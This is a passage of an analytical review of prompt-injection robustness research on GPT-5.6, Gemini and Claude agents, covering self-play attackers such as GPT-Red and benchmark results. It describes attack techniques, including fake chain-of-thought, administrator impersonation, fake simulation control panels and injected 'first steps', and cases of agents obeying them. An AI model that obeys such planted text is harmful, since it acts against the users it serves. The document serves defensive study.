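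The AgentLAB results suggest that this concern is justified. The demonstrations stopped nearly all the attacks that had still succeeded in CoER's own adaptive test, but lowered GPT-5.4's success rate by less than two points. Joint training had already cut that rate by more than half. The demonstrations may therefore have taught the agent to handle CoER's own attackers, while the more general robustness came from joint training. AgentLAB's tasks also differ from CoER's, so the choice of attacker may not fully explain the results.

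## GPT-Red and GPT-5.6: self-play between attacker and defender models

OpenAI has also trained attackers and defenders together, using far more computation than CoER did. It used the resulting attacker, GPT-Red, to make its GPT-5.6 models more robust. As with CoER, it is unclear how far the robustness extends to outside attackers, because GPT-Red and its earlier versions also wrote most of the attacks in OpenAI's tests.

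### The instruction hierarchy and the Atlas attacker

OpenAI's work on prompt injection builds on the instruction hierarchy, its 2024 ranking of the sources of a model's instructions. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the current version as a rule over four sources. From highest priority to lowest, these are the system message, the developer's message, the user's message and tool outputs. If C_i is the set of responses that satisfy source i, and B_0 is the set of all possible responses, the model works down the list:

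`B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i  if the two sets share a response;  otherwise B_i = B_(i−1)`

The model should therefore follow a lower-priority instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-priority one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model can't satisfy both, so it should disregard the user's request. The rule is less helpful against indirect injection. If the user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward some invoices, the two requests don't conflict, and a model that applied the rule literally would do both. The model also has to learn that text in a tool output has no authority of its own.

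In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The attacker could test a draft injection in a simulator, which ran the agent on it and returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. This gave it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's full reasoning. In one attack, it planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained the agent further, prioritizing attacks that still worked, and released the new version, but did not publish attack success rates from before or after this training.

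### IH-Challenge

Guo and colleagues then published a training method and results for GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model. In each task, a higher-priority message sets a rule that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN or always answering in valid JSON. A second language model writes a lower-priority message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. This attacker tests drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and uses the program's feedback to revise them, up to a fixed number of tries. The attacker's weights never change, so, as with PAIR in SecPO's training, the attacks get harder only because the defender improves.

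A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing whenever a password comes up. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. Leaving these requests out raised average robustness from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals from 95.0% to 83.1%.

The training carried over to agents, but the size of the gain depended on the test. On OpenAI's own fixed set of agent injections, the share the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%. The model also became slightly less useful in conversation, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

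Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attacks as they went. Those who succeeded against the same combination of model and task type shared a bounty, usually $510, which gave them a reason to work on the harder combinations and keep their methods secret. The success rate fell from 36.2% on the original model to 11.7% on the trained one, and to 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked each response. On the trained model, people made an average of 52 attempts per task, and about 0.4% of attempts succeeded.

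These success rates appear to count each person's assignment separately. People attacked the trained model in 265 assignments across 19 types of task, and about 31 of the assignments succeeded. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the 19 types at least one person broke, which would be a more useful measure for a public model that anyone can attack. The human attackers also tried only direct injections, on the same types of task used in training. When Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout the run. They suggested training the attacker and the defender at the same time.

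### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use, came from that idea. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker limited control over the defender's environment. In an indirect injection task, the attacker can change one tool output or a few files the agent will read, but not the user's configuration files or how a tool works. Its input usually includes the user's latest message and the original text at the injection point. Its goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting files. In a direct injection task, the attacker writes a single lower-priority message.

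GPT-Red can test an attack before submitting it. It saves a draft to a file, and a tool called defender_model inserts the draft into the task, runs the defender and returns the result with comments from judge models. Sometimes the tool also returns the defender's complete run and its token probabilities, which few real attackers could obtain. GPT-Red can write programs that test many variants at once. In one task, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly splitting up the possible numbers.

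Wallace and colleagues measured how much this feedback helps, using an attacker with no attack training on IH-Challenge tasks. With the same number of queries to the defender, an attacker that revised its attack after each response broke more tasks than one that made independent attempts, especially when both had many queries. This suggests that the number of tries does not fully explain why adaptive attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues did not include this comparison in their search.

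Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a place for the injection and a goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. Training discards the defender's responses to the drafts.
3. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules, for example that an altered tool output keeps the tool's normal format. An invalid attack earns nothing.
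4. The defender continues its task from the point where it reads the attack.
5. The attacker earns a reward if its goal succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity checks are necessary because an attacker can earn rewards without getting the defender to obey a forbidden instruction. In one example, the system message banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. In another, the system message required valid JSON, and the attacker asked for an object nested 50 levels deep, where a language model is likely to misplace a bracket. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous edge cases. Some direct "injections" in their results are therefore closer to grading errors or ordinary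 mistakes.

GPT-Red trained against many defenders at once. In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on one narrow class of attack. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, attacks that succeeded against one defender did not always work on the other eight, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses. Self-play also seems to have avoided the cycling that ARLAS was designed to prevent, since later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender, old or new.

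OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Early in training, the attacker told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later it produced "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the style of the defender's private reasoning. In one such attack, a search result contained what looked like the agent's own thoughts about an invented policy, and the agent ran the command recommended there. Like the models that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent seems to have judged where a text came from partly by its style.

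### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper version; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI trained all three using reinforcement learning that included GPT-Red's attacks. According to OpenAI's blog post *GPT-Red* (2026), it generated these attacks after GPT-Red had finished training. Neither the post nor the paper describes GPT-Red continuing to learn from the GPT-5.6 models as they improved.

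OpenAI calls this adversarial training, but it may not fit the min-max objective closely. Self-play optimized the attacker against defenders other than GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 then learned from the finished attacker's output, much as SecPO's Qwen model learned from saved attacks. It is unclear from the published accounts whether GPT-Red could test its draft attacks on the current version of GPT-5.6 during that training.

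Earlier, weaker versions of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for previous releases, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to the blog post. This difference affects how to interpret the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports how each model performed against known injections. The first column of scores covers attacks in connectors, which link the model to services such as Gmail, and the second covers stronger attacks in web search results and function outputs.

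| Model | Connector attacks resisted | Search and function-calling attacks resisted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% |

The largest gain on connectors came with GPT-5.2. If the blog post is right, OpenAI achieved it without GPT-Red's predecessors.

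By either account, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had both trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. GPT-5.5 also resisted every known connector attack. GPT-Red still found attacks that worked against both models. So far, training on one version of the attacker has not protected a model from the next version.

### The attacker on unfamiliar scenarios

OpenAI makes claims about how well both the attacker and the models trained on its attacks generalize. To test the attacker, Wallace and colleagues reused scenarios from a public prompt injection competition, with environments and goals that GPT-Red had not trained on. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

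The 71-point gap reflects both GPT-Red's skill and its access to a tool for testing draft attacks on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, which had no attack training, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without seeing GPT-5.1's response, and much better when it could test drafts with the tool. GPT-Red did better still with the same tool and number of queries, so its training also contributed. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

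GPT-Red also attacked a deployed agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the system and a simulation to practice on, but had to succeed against the real agent without fully knowing how it worked. By pretending to be a trusted administrator, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. In a third test, GPT-Red and the untrained GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. They progressed equally well on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones.

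This is good evidence that self-play produces a capable attacker, but it doesn't yet show whether the defenders are robust. Even if an attacker works in new environments, models trained on its attacks could still be vulnerable to a different attacker.

### Defenders trained against three attackers

The clearest evidence that self-play helps defenders comes from a smaller experiment, in which Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model on direct injections from one of three attackers. The first was a fixed language model that wrote attacks without testing them. The second was also fixed but could revise its attacks using defender_model, much like the attacker in IH-Challenge. The third trained alongside the defender through self-play. On held-out direct injections, the defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

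But the test probably favored self-play. It seems to have used the same six benchmarks as OpenAI's later tests of GPT-5.6, and five of them consist largely of attacks from other trained OpenAI attackers. These attacks would be more similar to what a defender had seen in training if it had trained against a trained attacker. The sixth benchmark, Tensor Trust, contains human attacks, but Wallace and colleagues report only the average over the benchmarks. They also don't say whether the three defenders had the same amount of compute. The experiment is therefore evidence that self-play works better than training against a fixed attacker for resisting the kind of attacks self-play produces, but it doesn't show how much self-play helps against other kinds.

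### How GPT-5.6 did on held-out attacks

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on three sets of held-out attacks, which differed from the training data to varying degrees. For the first, they sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. For the second, they held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search or function calling. For the third, they held out the whole domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best one. Mistakes in the labels and grading may account for some of the failures.

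These sets contain kinds of attack that had worked before, so an average attempt would succeed less often. Even so, failure rates between 11% and nearly 50% are far higher than the figures OpenAI emphasizes, which come from other tests:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | What the rate counts | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, running live | all attempts | about 0.05% |
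| Direct, fake chain-of-thought | earlier trained attacker | saved attacks | 4.1% |
| Indirect, competition scenarios | GPT-Red, running live | all attempts | 3.77% |
| Indirect, competition attacks | humans | saved attacks | 0% |

The two live figures are for Sol and come from results that OpenAI added to the system card in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives indirect rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the smaller models.

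Only the last row tests attacks that no OpenAI attacker wrote. Both the attacks and the people who wrote them were new to GPT-5.6, but nobody adapted the attacks to it. The third row has new scenarios and an attacker that responds to the model, but GPT-5.6 trained on that attacker's output. The first row's tasks also resemble the training tasks. None of the four rows tests an unfamiliar attacker that uses feedback from the target model, which is the kind of attack that broke Meta-SecAlign.

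About one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded (0.05%), but that rate is a poor estimate of the worst case. The saved fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time, about 80 times as often, so an attacker who reused them might do far better than GPT-Red did on average. However, the two tests used different tasks and grading, and some of the 4.1% may be grading errors. The same attacks succeeded 94.8% of the time on GPT-5.1. The blog post gives rounder figures for this class of attack, over 95% on GPT-5.1 and below 10% on Sol.

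OpenAI also reports six times fewer failures on its hardest direct benchmark than with its best production model from four months earlier. It doesn't give either failure rate, so attacks could still succeed, for example, 10% of the time (down from 60%) or 0.1% of the time (down from 0.6%).

Both live rates are per-attempt averages, which the system card calculates by dividing successful attacks by queries to the defender. If those queries include GPT-Red's practice drafts, the rates understate how often its final attack works. OpenAI has not published an ASR@k. If attempts were independent, a 3.77% success rate per attempt would give an ASR@20 of about 54%, which is probably too high. The 3.77% also can't be compared with the 84% on GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios rather than attempts.

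It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with earlier releases, which also differ in size, general ability and other training, and it has not published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI says that the model's ordinary capabilities did not decline and that it does not simply refuse more, but gives no figures for either claim in the blog post or the paper.

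Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several conversation turns. It also controls only one message or a small set of files, while a real attacker might plant text in several places. The tests don't include gradient-based attacks, although OpenAI has the weights needed to run them. However, the live indirect test left out the monitors and other protections in OpenAI's products, so attacks succeeded more often than a real attacker's would.

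In August, OpenAI replaced the models behind ordinary ChatGPT conversations with new versions of Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* update card (2026) reports results for the new Sol only on the known connector attacks, which the model resisted every time. The GPT-Red results apply to the July versions, which remained in use in OpenAI's coding product and in ChatGPT Work.

### A small outside attacker against GPT-5.6

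Independent tests of the releases before GPT-5.6 show progress, but less than OpenAI's own tests do. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%. The rate for GPT-5-Nano was lower still, at 8.4%, perhaps only because it is a weaker agent. GPT-5.5 had a perfect score on OpenAI's connector attacks, but attacks on it succeeded 20.8% of the time on DTaP-Bench.

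The most informative outside test of GPT-5.6 is *Climbing the Hill* (2026), by Yin, Jin and colleagues, academic researchers who include some of PISmith's creators. They first trained PISmith's attacker directly against Luna and Terra on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks. Neither it nor RL-Hammer ever succeeded, so the attackers had nothing to learn from. An evaluation that ended there would have reported a 0% attack success rate for two strong adaptive attacks.

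Yin and colleagues solved the problem by training the same small attacker, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, against GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra, each more robust than the last. Before each stage, they checked that the attacker could occasionally succeed against the next target. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, it failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After training on Luna as well, it succeeded against Terra in 1.9% of attempts, which was enough for it to keep learning. The first target also mattered. When training began with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini instead, the attacker broke only 1.4% of cases on Luna within ten attempts.

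The table gives the final attacker's results on all 560 AgentDyn test cases.

| Target | Used to train this attacker? | Success per attempt | ASR@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | no | 21.4% | 47.3% |

The three models looked about equally safe in OpenAI's test, which used GPT-Red, the attacker they were trained against. Only 2.94% of its indirect attempts succeeded against Luna, slightly fewer than against Terra or Sol. But here, almost 70% of attempts against Luna succeeded, and it was by far the easiest of the three to attack.

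The two tests use different tasks and goals as well as different attackers, and at least some of AgentDyn's goals are mild, such as posting a comment that praises a project. A model may resist stealing credentials better than it resists taking an unnecessary but harmless action. The 560 cases also include the GitHub tasks used for training. Leaving those out lowers the rates for Terra, but ten attempts still broke 45.0% of the daily-life cases and 31.7% of the shopping cases. On AgentDojo, which the attacker had never trained on, the attacker broke 29.9% of cases against Terra. An attacker trained only as far as Luna broke 72.5% of AgentDojo cases against Luna. Giving Terra more time to reason lowered its ASR@10 on AgentDyn only from 45.0% to 43.6%.

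The injections also changed as the targets became more robust. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini ordered the agent to abandon the user's task. Later attackers kept the user's task and described the attacker's action as a step that had to come first. The Terra attacker's example was the shortest and applied the least pressure. It restated the user's request as a numbered list with the extra step at the top. Such an injection contradicts nothing the user said, so the instruction hierarchy's rule doesn't exclude it.

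The same attacker also worked against other kinds of defense. It broke 87.1% of AgentDyn cases within ten attempts on a Qwen3.6-27B model trained with SecOPD, despite having had no training against that model. Static attacks had succeeded against the model 3.6% of the time.

Sol held up much better than the smaller models, but it also faced a weaker test. Yin and colleagues lacked the resources to train an attacker against it, so its 7.3% comes from injections developed for Terra. The attacker already succeeds in 2.9% of attempts against Sol, compared with 1.9% against Terra when it began learning to attack that model. Further training against Sol would therefore probably raise the success rate, though nobody has shown by how much. Yin and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, the flagship of OpenAI's next generation, and the result for GPT-6 Luna, its small relative, is weak evidence of how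 Astra would do.

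## Gemini and Claude attacked in working agent environments

Google and Anthropic also train Gemini and Claude against prompt injection, but they don't release the weights. Outsiders therefore can't compare either model with a copy that lacks this training, the way Chen, Peng and colleagues did with Qwen. The available evidence comes from the companies' own tests, a large public competition and an academic benchmark.

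### Gemini and the calendar tool

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested whether robustness training carries over to a tool not used in the training. Google ran automated attacks on an agent with an email tool. The attacker controlled one email and tried to make the agent send the user's private information to an outsider. Google then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore the resulting injections and carry out the user's request.

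Google tested the fine-tuned model by rerunning the same attack algorithms, this time optimizing the injections against that model. It did this for the email tool and for a calendar tool held out of training. The table includes one of these algorithms, the tree search TAP.

| Attack | ASR without the fine-tuning | ASR with the fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed set of injections | 92% | 18% |
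| TAP, email tool | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP, calendar tool | 100% | 94.6% |

The training looks far more effective against fixed injections than against TAP, a pattern similar to Meta-SecAlign's. The calendar result is more surprising because the training had included TAP's injections, yet it gave almost no protection against TAP once the tool changed.

Robustness to adaptive attacks can carry over to new tools. SecPO trained on thousands of varied text tasks with no tools, and it resisted a genetic search on AgentDojo. Google's training attacks used only an email tool, so the model may have learned something specific to email. The calendar agent may also have been easier to attack from the start. TAP succeeded almost every time on both tools without the fine-tuning, so those success rates don't show whether one tool needed a much longer search.

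There is less public data on Google's later models. In February 2026, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only AI developer that publishes numbers on prompt injection. The best evidence on newer Gemini models comes from the public competition described below.

### How Anthropic trains Claude

Anthropic puts injections into simulated web pages and uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for recognizing them and refusing to comply. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that some of these injections are written to sound authoritative or urgent. According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a later post about its browser extension, the attacks come from a growing library supplied by internal automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models.

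Each Claude model therefore learns from saved attacks that worked on earlier Claude models, much as GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks. Anthropic doesn't say whether its automated attackers also search for new attacks against a model while it is training.

### Claude in browsers, code and graphical interfaces

Anthropic's products add safeguards around the model, such as detectors that scan web pages for injections. Only results without these safeguards measure how much training protects the model itself. The table collects results from Anthropic's posts and system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each model. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reproduces the coding figures, and VentureBeat reports the figures for computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface.

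| Test | Model | Rate | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser, automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Sonnet 4.5 | per attack | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Browser, automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | per attack | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Browser, attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | per attack | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Browser, attacks from professional testers | Opus 5 | per attack | 3.8% | 0% |
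| Coding | Opus 4.5 | ASR@200 | 17.5% | – |
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | ASR@200 | 0% | – |
| Computer use, with extended thinking | Opus 4.6 | one attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Computer use, with extended thinking | Opus 4.6 | ASR@200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The per-attack rates count only attacks that the model encountered, because an agent sometimes never opens the page that contains the injection.

Newer models do better within each test. Without safeguards, the success rate of the professional testers' attacks fell from 17.6% on Opus 4.5 to 3.8% on Opus 5. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that agent safety improved most over Opus 4.8 in resistance to injections in coding, computer use and browsing.

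Some of this improvement may come from training on the test attacks. Outside testers supply attacks to the training library and also supplied the attacks for the newer browser test. Anthropic doesn't say whether it kept the test attacks out of the library. If attacks that broke Opus 4.5 went into Opus 5's training, the drop to 3.8% partly measures resistance to attacks Opus 5 was trained on. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the testers revised their attacks against Opus 5, so the test may have been static for that model.

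Such results go out of date quickly. No attack in the older browser test succeeded against Opus 5, even without safeguards, and Anthropic retired the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports a 0% attack success rate, across 129 browser scenarios in the Opus 5 system card. Since stronger attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time without safeguards, either the attacks in those scenarios were weaker or safeguards were on.

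Safeguards can also fail against unfamiliar attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic's improved safeguards cut the automated attacker's success rate on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The strongest safeguards from that month lowered the professional testers' success rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Anthropic has since retrained its detectors and added a classifier that compares each action with the user's request before the agent carries it out. With both changes, none of the testers' attacks succeeded against Opus 5. The classifier may help because, like the checks in RETA, it doesn't need to recognize the attack text, but Anthropic doesn't report its effect separately.

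A new model is not always more robust than the last. According to *The model regressed. The harness shipped*, an account of the Opus 4.8 system card, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded in 9.6% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 6.0% against Opus 4.7 on a Gray Swan benchmark, with extended thinking turned on for both models.

### A public competition with 41 scenarios

The companies chose the attackers in these tests, but anyone could enter the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan ran it over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and several of the companies whose models were tested helped design it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%).

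Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved ordinary tools, such as email or home automation, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved computer use. Each began partway through a conversation that participants could read. They were told which harmful action to cause, and they wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker uses a marketing message to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read. Participants saw the agent's response and could revise the attack as often as they liked, but they didn't know which model they were attacking. Most of the models ran with reasoning turned off.

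To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the action and keep the agent from revealing it in its reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. They succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The open-weight models, including Meta-SecAlign-70B, were generally easier to attack than the Claude and GPT families.

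The concealment requirement makes these rates lower than the attack success rates in most other studies. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those passed the second check. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it obeyed the injection in about 2% of attempts.

Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 320 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of succeeding, participants would have broken it in about 30 scenarios. Successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of scenarios, although participants also spread their effort unevenly. A large crowd failed to break Opus 4.5 in most scenarios, whereas people broke everything in Nasr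 and colleagues' contest.

The conditions partly favored the attackers, since a stranger sending an email can't normally read the agent's conversation first. But each attack had only one injection point and one turn to work. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, which seems too strong because a better attacker can exceed them. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red later succeeded in many more of these scenarios than the human participants did. Gray Swan has kept adding new scenarios and models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds between the start of 2026 and August.

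### Attacks that carried over

Dziemian and colleagues then sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and replayed them unchanged against all 13 models and two others. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 45% of the injections, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro followed 16%. Gemini 3 Pro did clearly better, but it was not in the competition, so none of the attacks had been developed against it.

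How well an attack transferred depended strongly on which model it had first broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates between 44% and 81%. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's low overall attack success rate includes replays of its own 44 attacks, at least half of which worked again. Attacks that had first broken other models succeeded against it less than 2% of the time.

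This suggests that a training library made from attacks on weak models would contain few attacks that work on a strong one. It also fits the results in *Climbing the Hill*, where an attacker needed practice on increasingly robust targets before it could break GPT-5.6 Terra. However, the pattern may come partly from the participants' behavior, because they could develop an attack on an easy model and adapt it for a harder one.

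Some attacks also carried over between environments. The broadest group consisted of 63 nearly identical texts by one participant, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation and supplied a fake control panel. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A person who finds such a template can attack a new agent with very little extra work, while the developer has to protect every environment.

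### Revising an attack over 15 rounds

Neither the competition nor Anthropic's tests separate the effect of feedback from that of repeated attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) kept the scenarios and models fixed and varied the number of rounds. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios, with five runs for each combination. After each failure, the attacker read the defender's response and wrote a new injection, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

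| Defender | ASR in the first round | ASR within 15 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

By themselves, these figures don't show that the attacker learned anything. If each attempt against Gemini had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 14% of the time. With 315 runs per defender, a first-round rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

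Jain and colleagues tested this directly on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's responses succeeded in 13 of 36 runs. With the same limit of 15 attempts, an attacker that couldn't see them succeeded in none. This is much stronger evidence that revision matters, but an attacker with no memory may write nearly the same message 15 times. The difference therefore combines the benefit of the defender's feedback with the benefit of avoiding repetition.

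The size of the increase over 15 rounds also depends on the benchmark's design. Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which favors a low success rate in the first round and a higher one in the last. As attackers, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16.8% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. The agents had no real tools, and a program checked only their written output for a forbidden decision, action or piece of information.

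Letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5% in another three-scenario test. Memory would not protect an agent that starts a new session for each email in an attacker's series.

### Why some environments are easier to attack

Attack success can differ more between environments than between models. Given 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 without safeguards, Anthropic's attacker never succeeded in the coding test but succeeded in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios. With safeguards, the computer-use rate was 57.1%. These two rates equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the computer-use test may contain only 14 scenarios. Even then, the gap between coding and computer use would be far too large to be chance, but the effect of the safeguards would be a difference of only three scenarios.

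In the competition, attempts succeeded 4.82% of the time with ordinary tools, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. The order varies by model, and computer use was the most vulnerable setting for both Opus 4.5 (1.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2%). The overall figures understate how vulnerable computer use is relative to the other settings, because the computer use figure excludes three models that can't process images, including Meta-SecAlign. All three were less robust than the Claude models.

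Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because the scenarios used real coding transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training. That would fit Google's results with the calendar tool, but nobody outside the companies can check what the training contained. Dziemian and colleagues also ranked 27 attack strategies by success rate, and the top three for each setting were almost entirely different. Another possible explanation, then, is that a model trained on attacks from one setting sees few examples of what works best in another.

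The categories also hide large differences between individual tasks. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and must not reveal it. An Opus attacker obtained the password from Opus 4.6 in 38 of 60 runs and from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12. In another scenario, the agent recommends whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. This attack never succeeded against Opus 4.6 but succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 47 of 60 runs. Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios for larger tests because the first results had differed so much, but the differences remained in the larger tests.

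Changing the instructions can also protect one task but not another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the agent to distrust later text that contradicts the main document. Successful attacks on the paper decision fell from 13 of 45 runs to none, but the password leaked in 18 of 45 runs both with and without the paragraph.

### Capability, training and safeguards

The competition provides little evidence that more capable models resist injections better because they understand the situation better. Across its models, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was −0.31 and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open-weight model, both scored about 85% on those questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and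 training matter more than its general ability.

Within the Claude family, the larger models were more robust, which could be due to ability, different training or both. Reasoning may also affect robustness. In the replay experiment, attacks worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. In Anthropic's coding test, extended thinking lowered the ASR@200 on Opus 4.5 from 17.5% to 10.0%. A new release that reasons more by default could therefore be more robust even if its training against injections hasn't changed.

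A developer can isolate the effect of safeguards by turning them off, as Anthropic did. The effect of training is harder to isolate, as with GPT-5.6, because successive models differ in much more than the attacks used in training. Anthropic could measure it by training a second copy of a model without the injections and running the same adaptive attacks on both.
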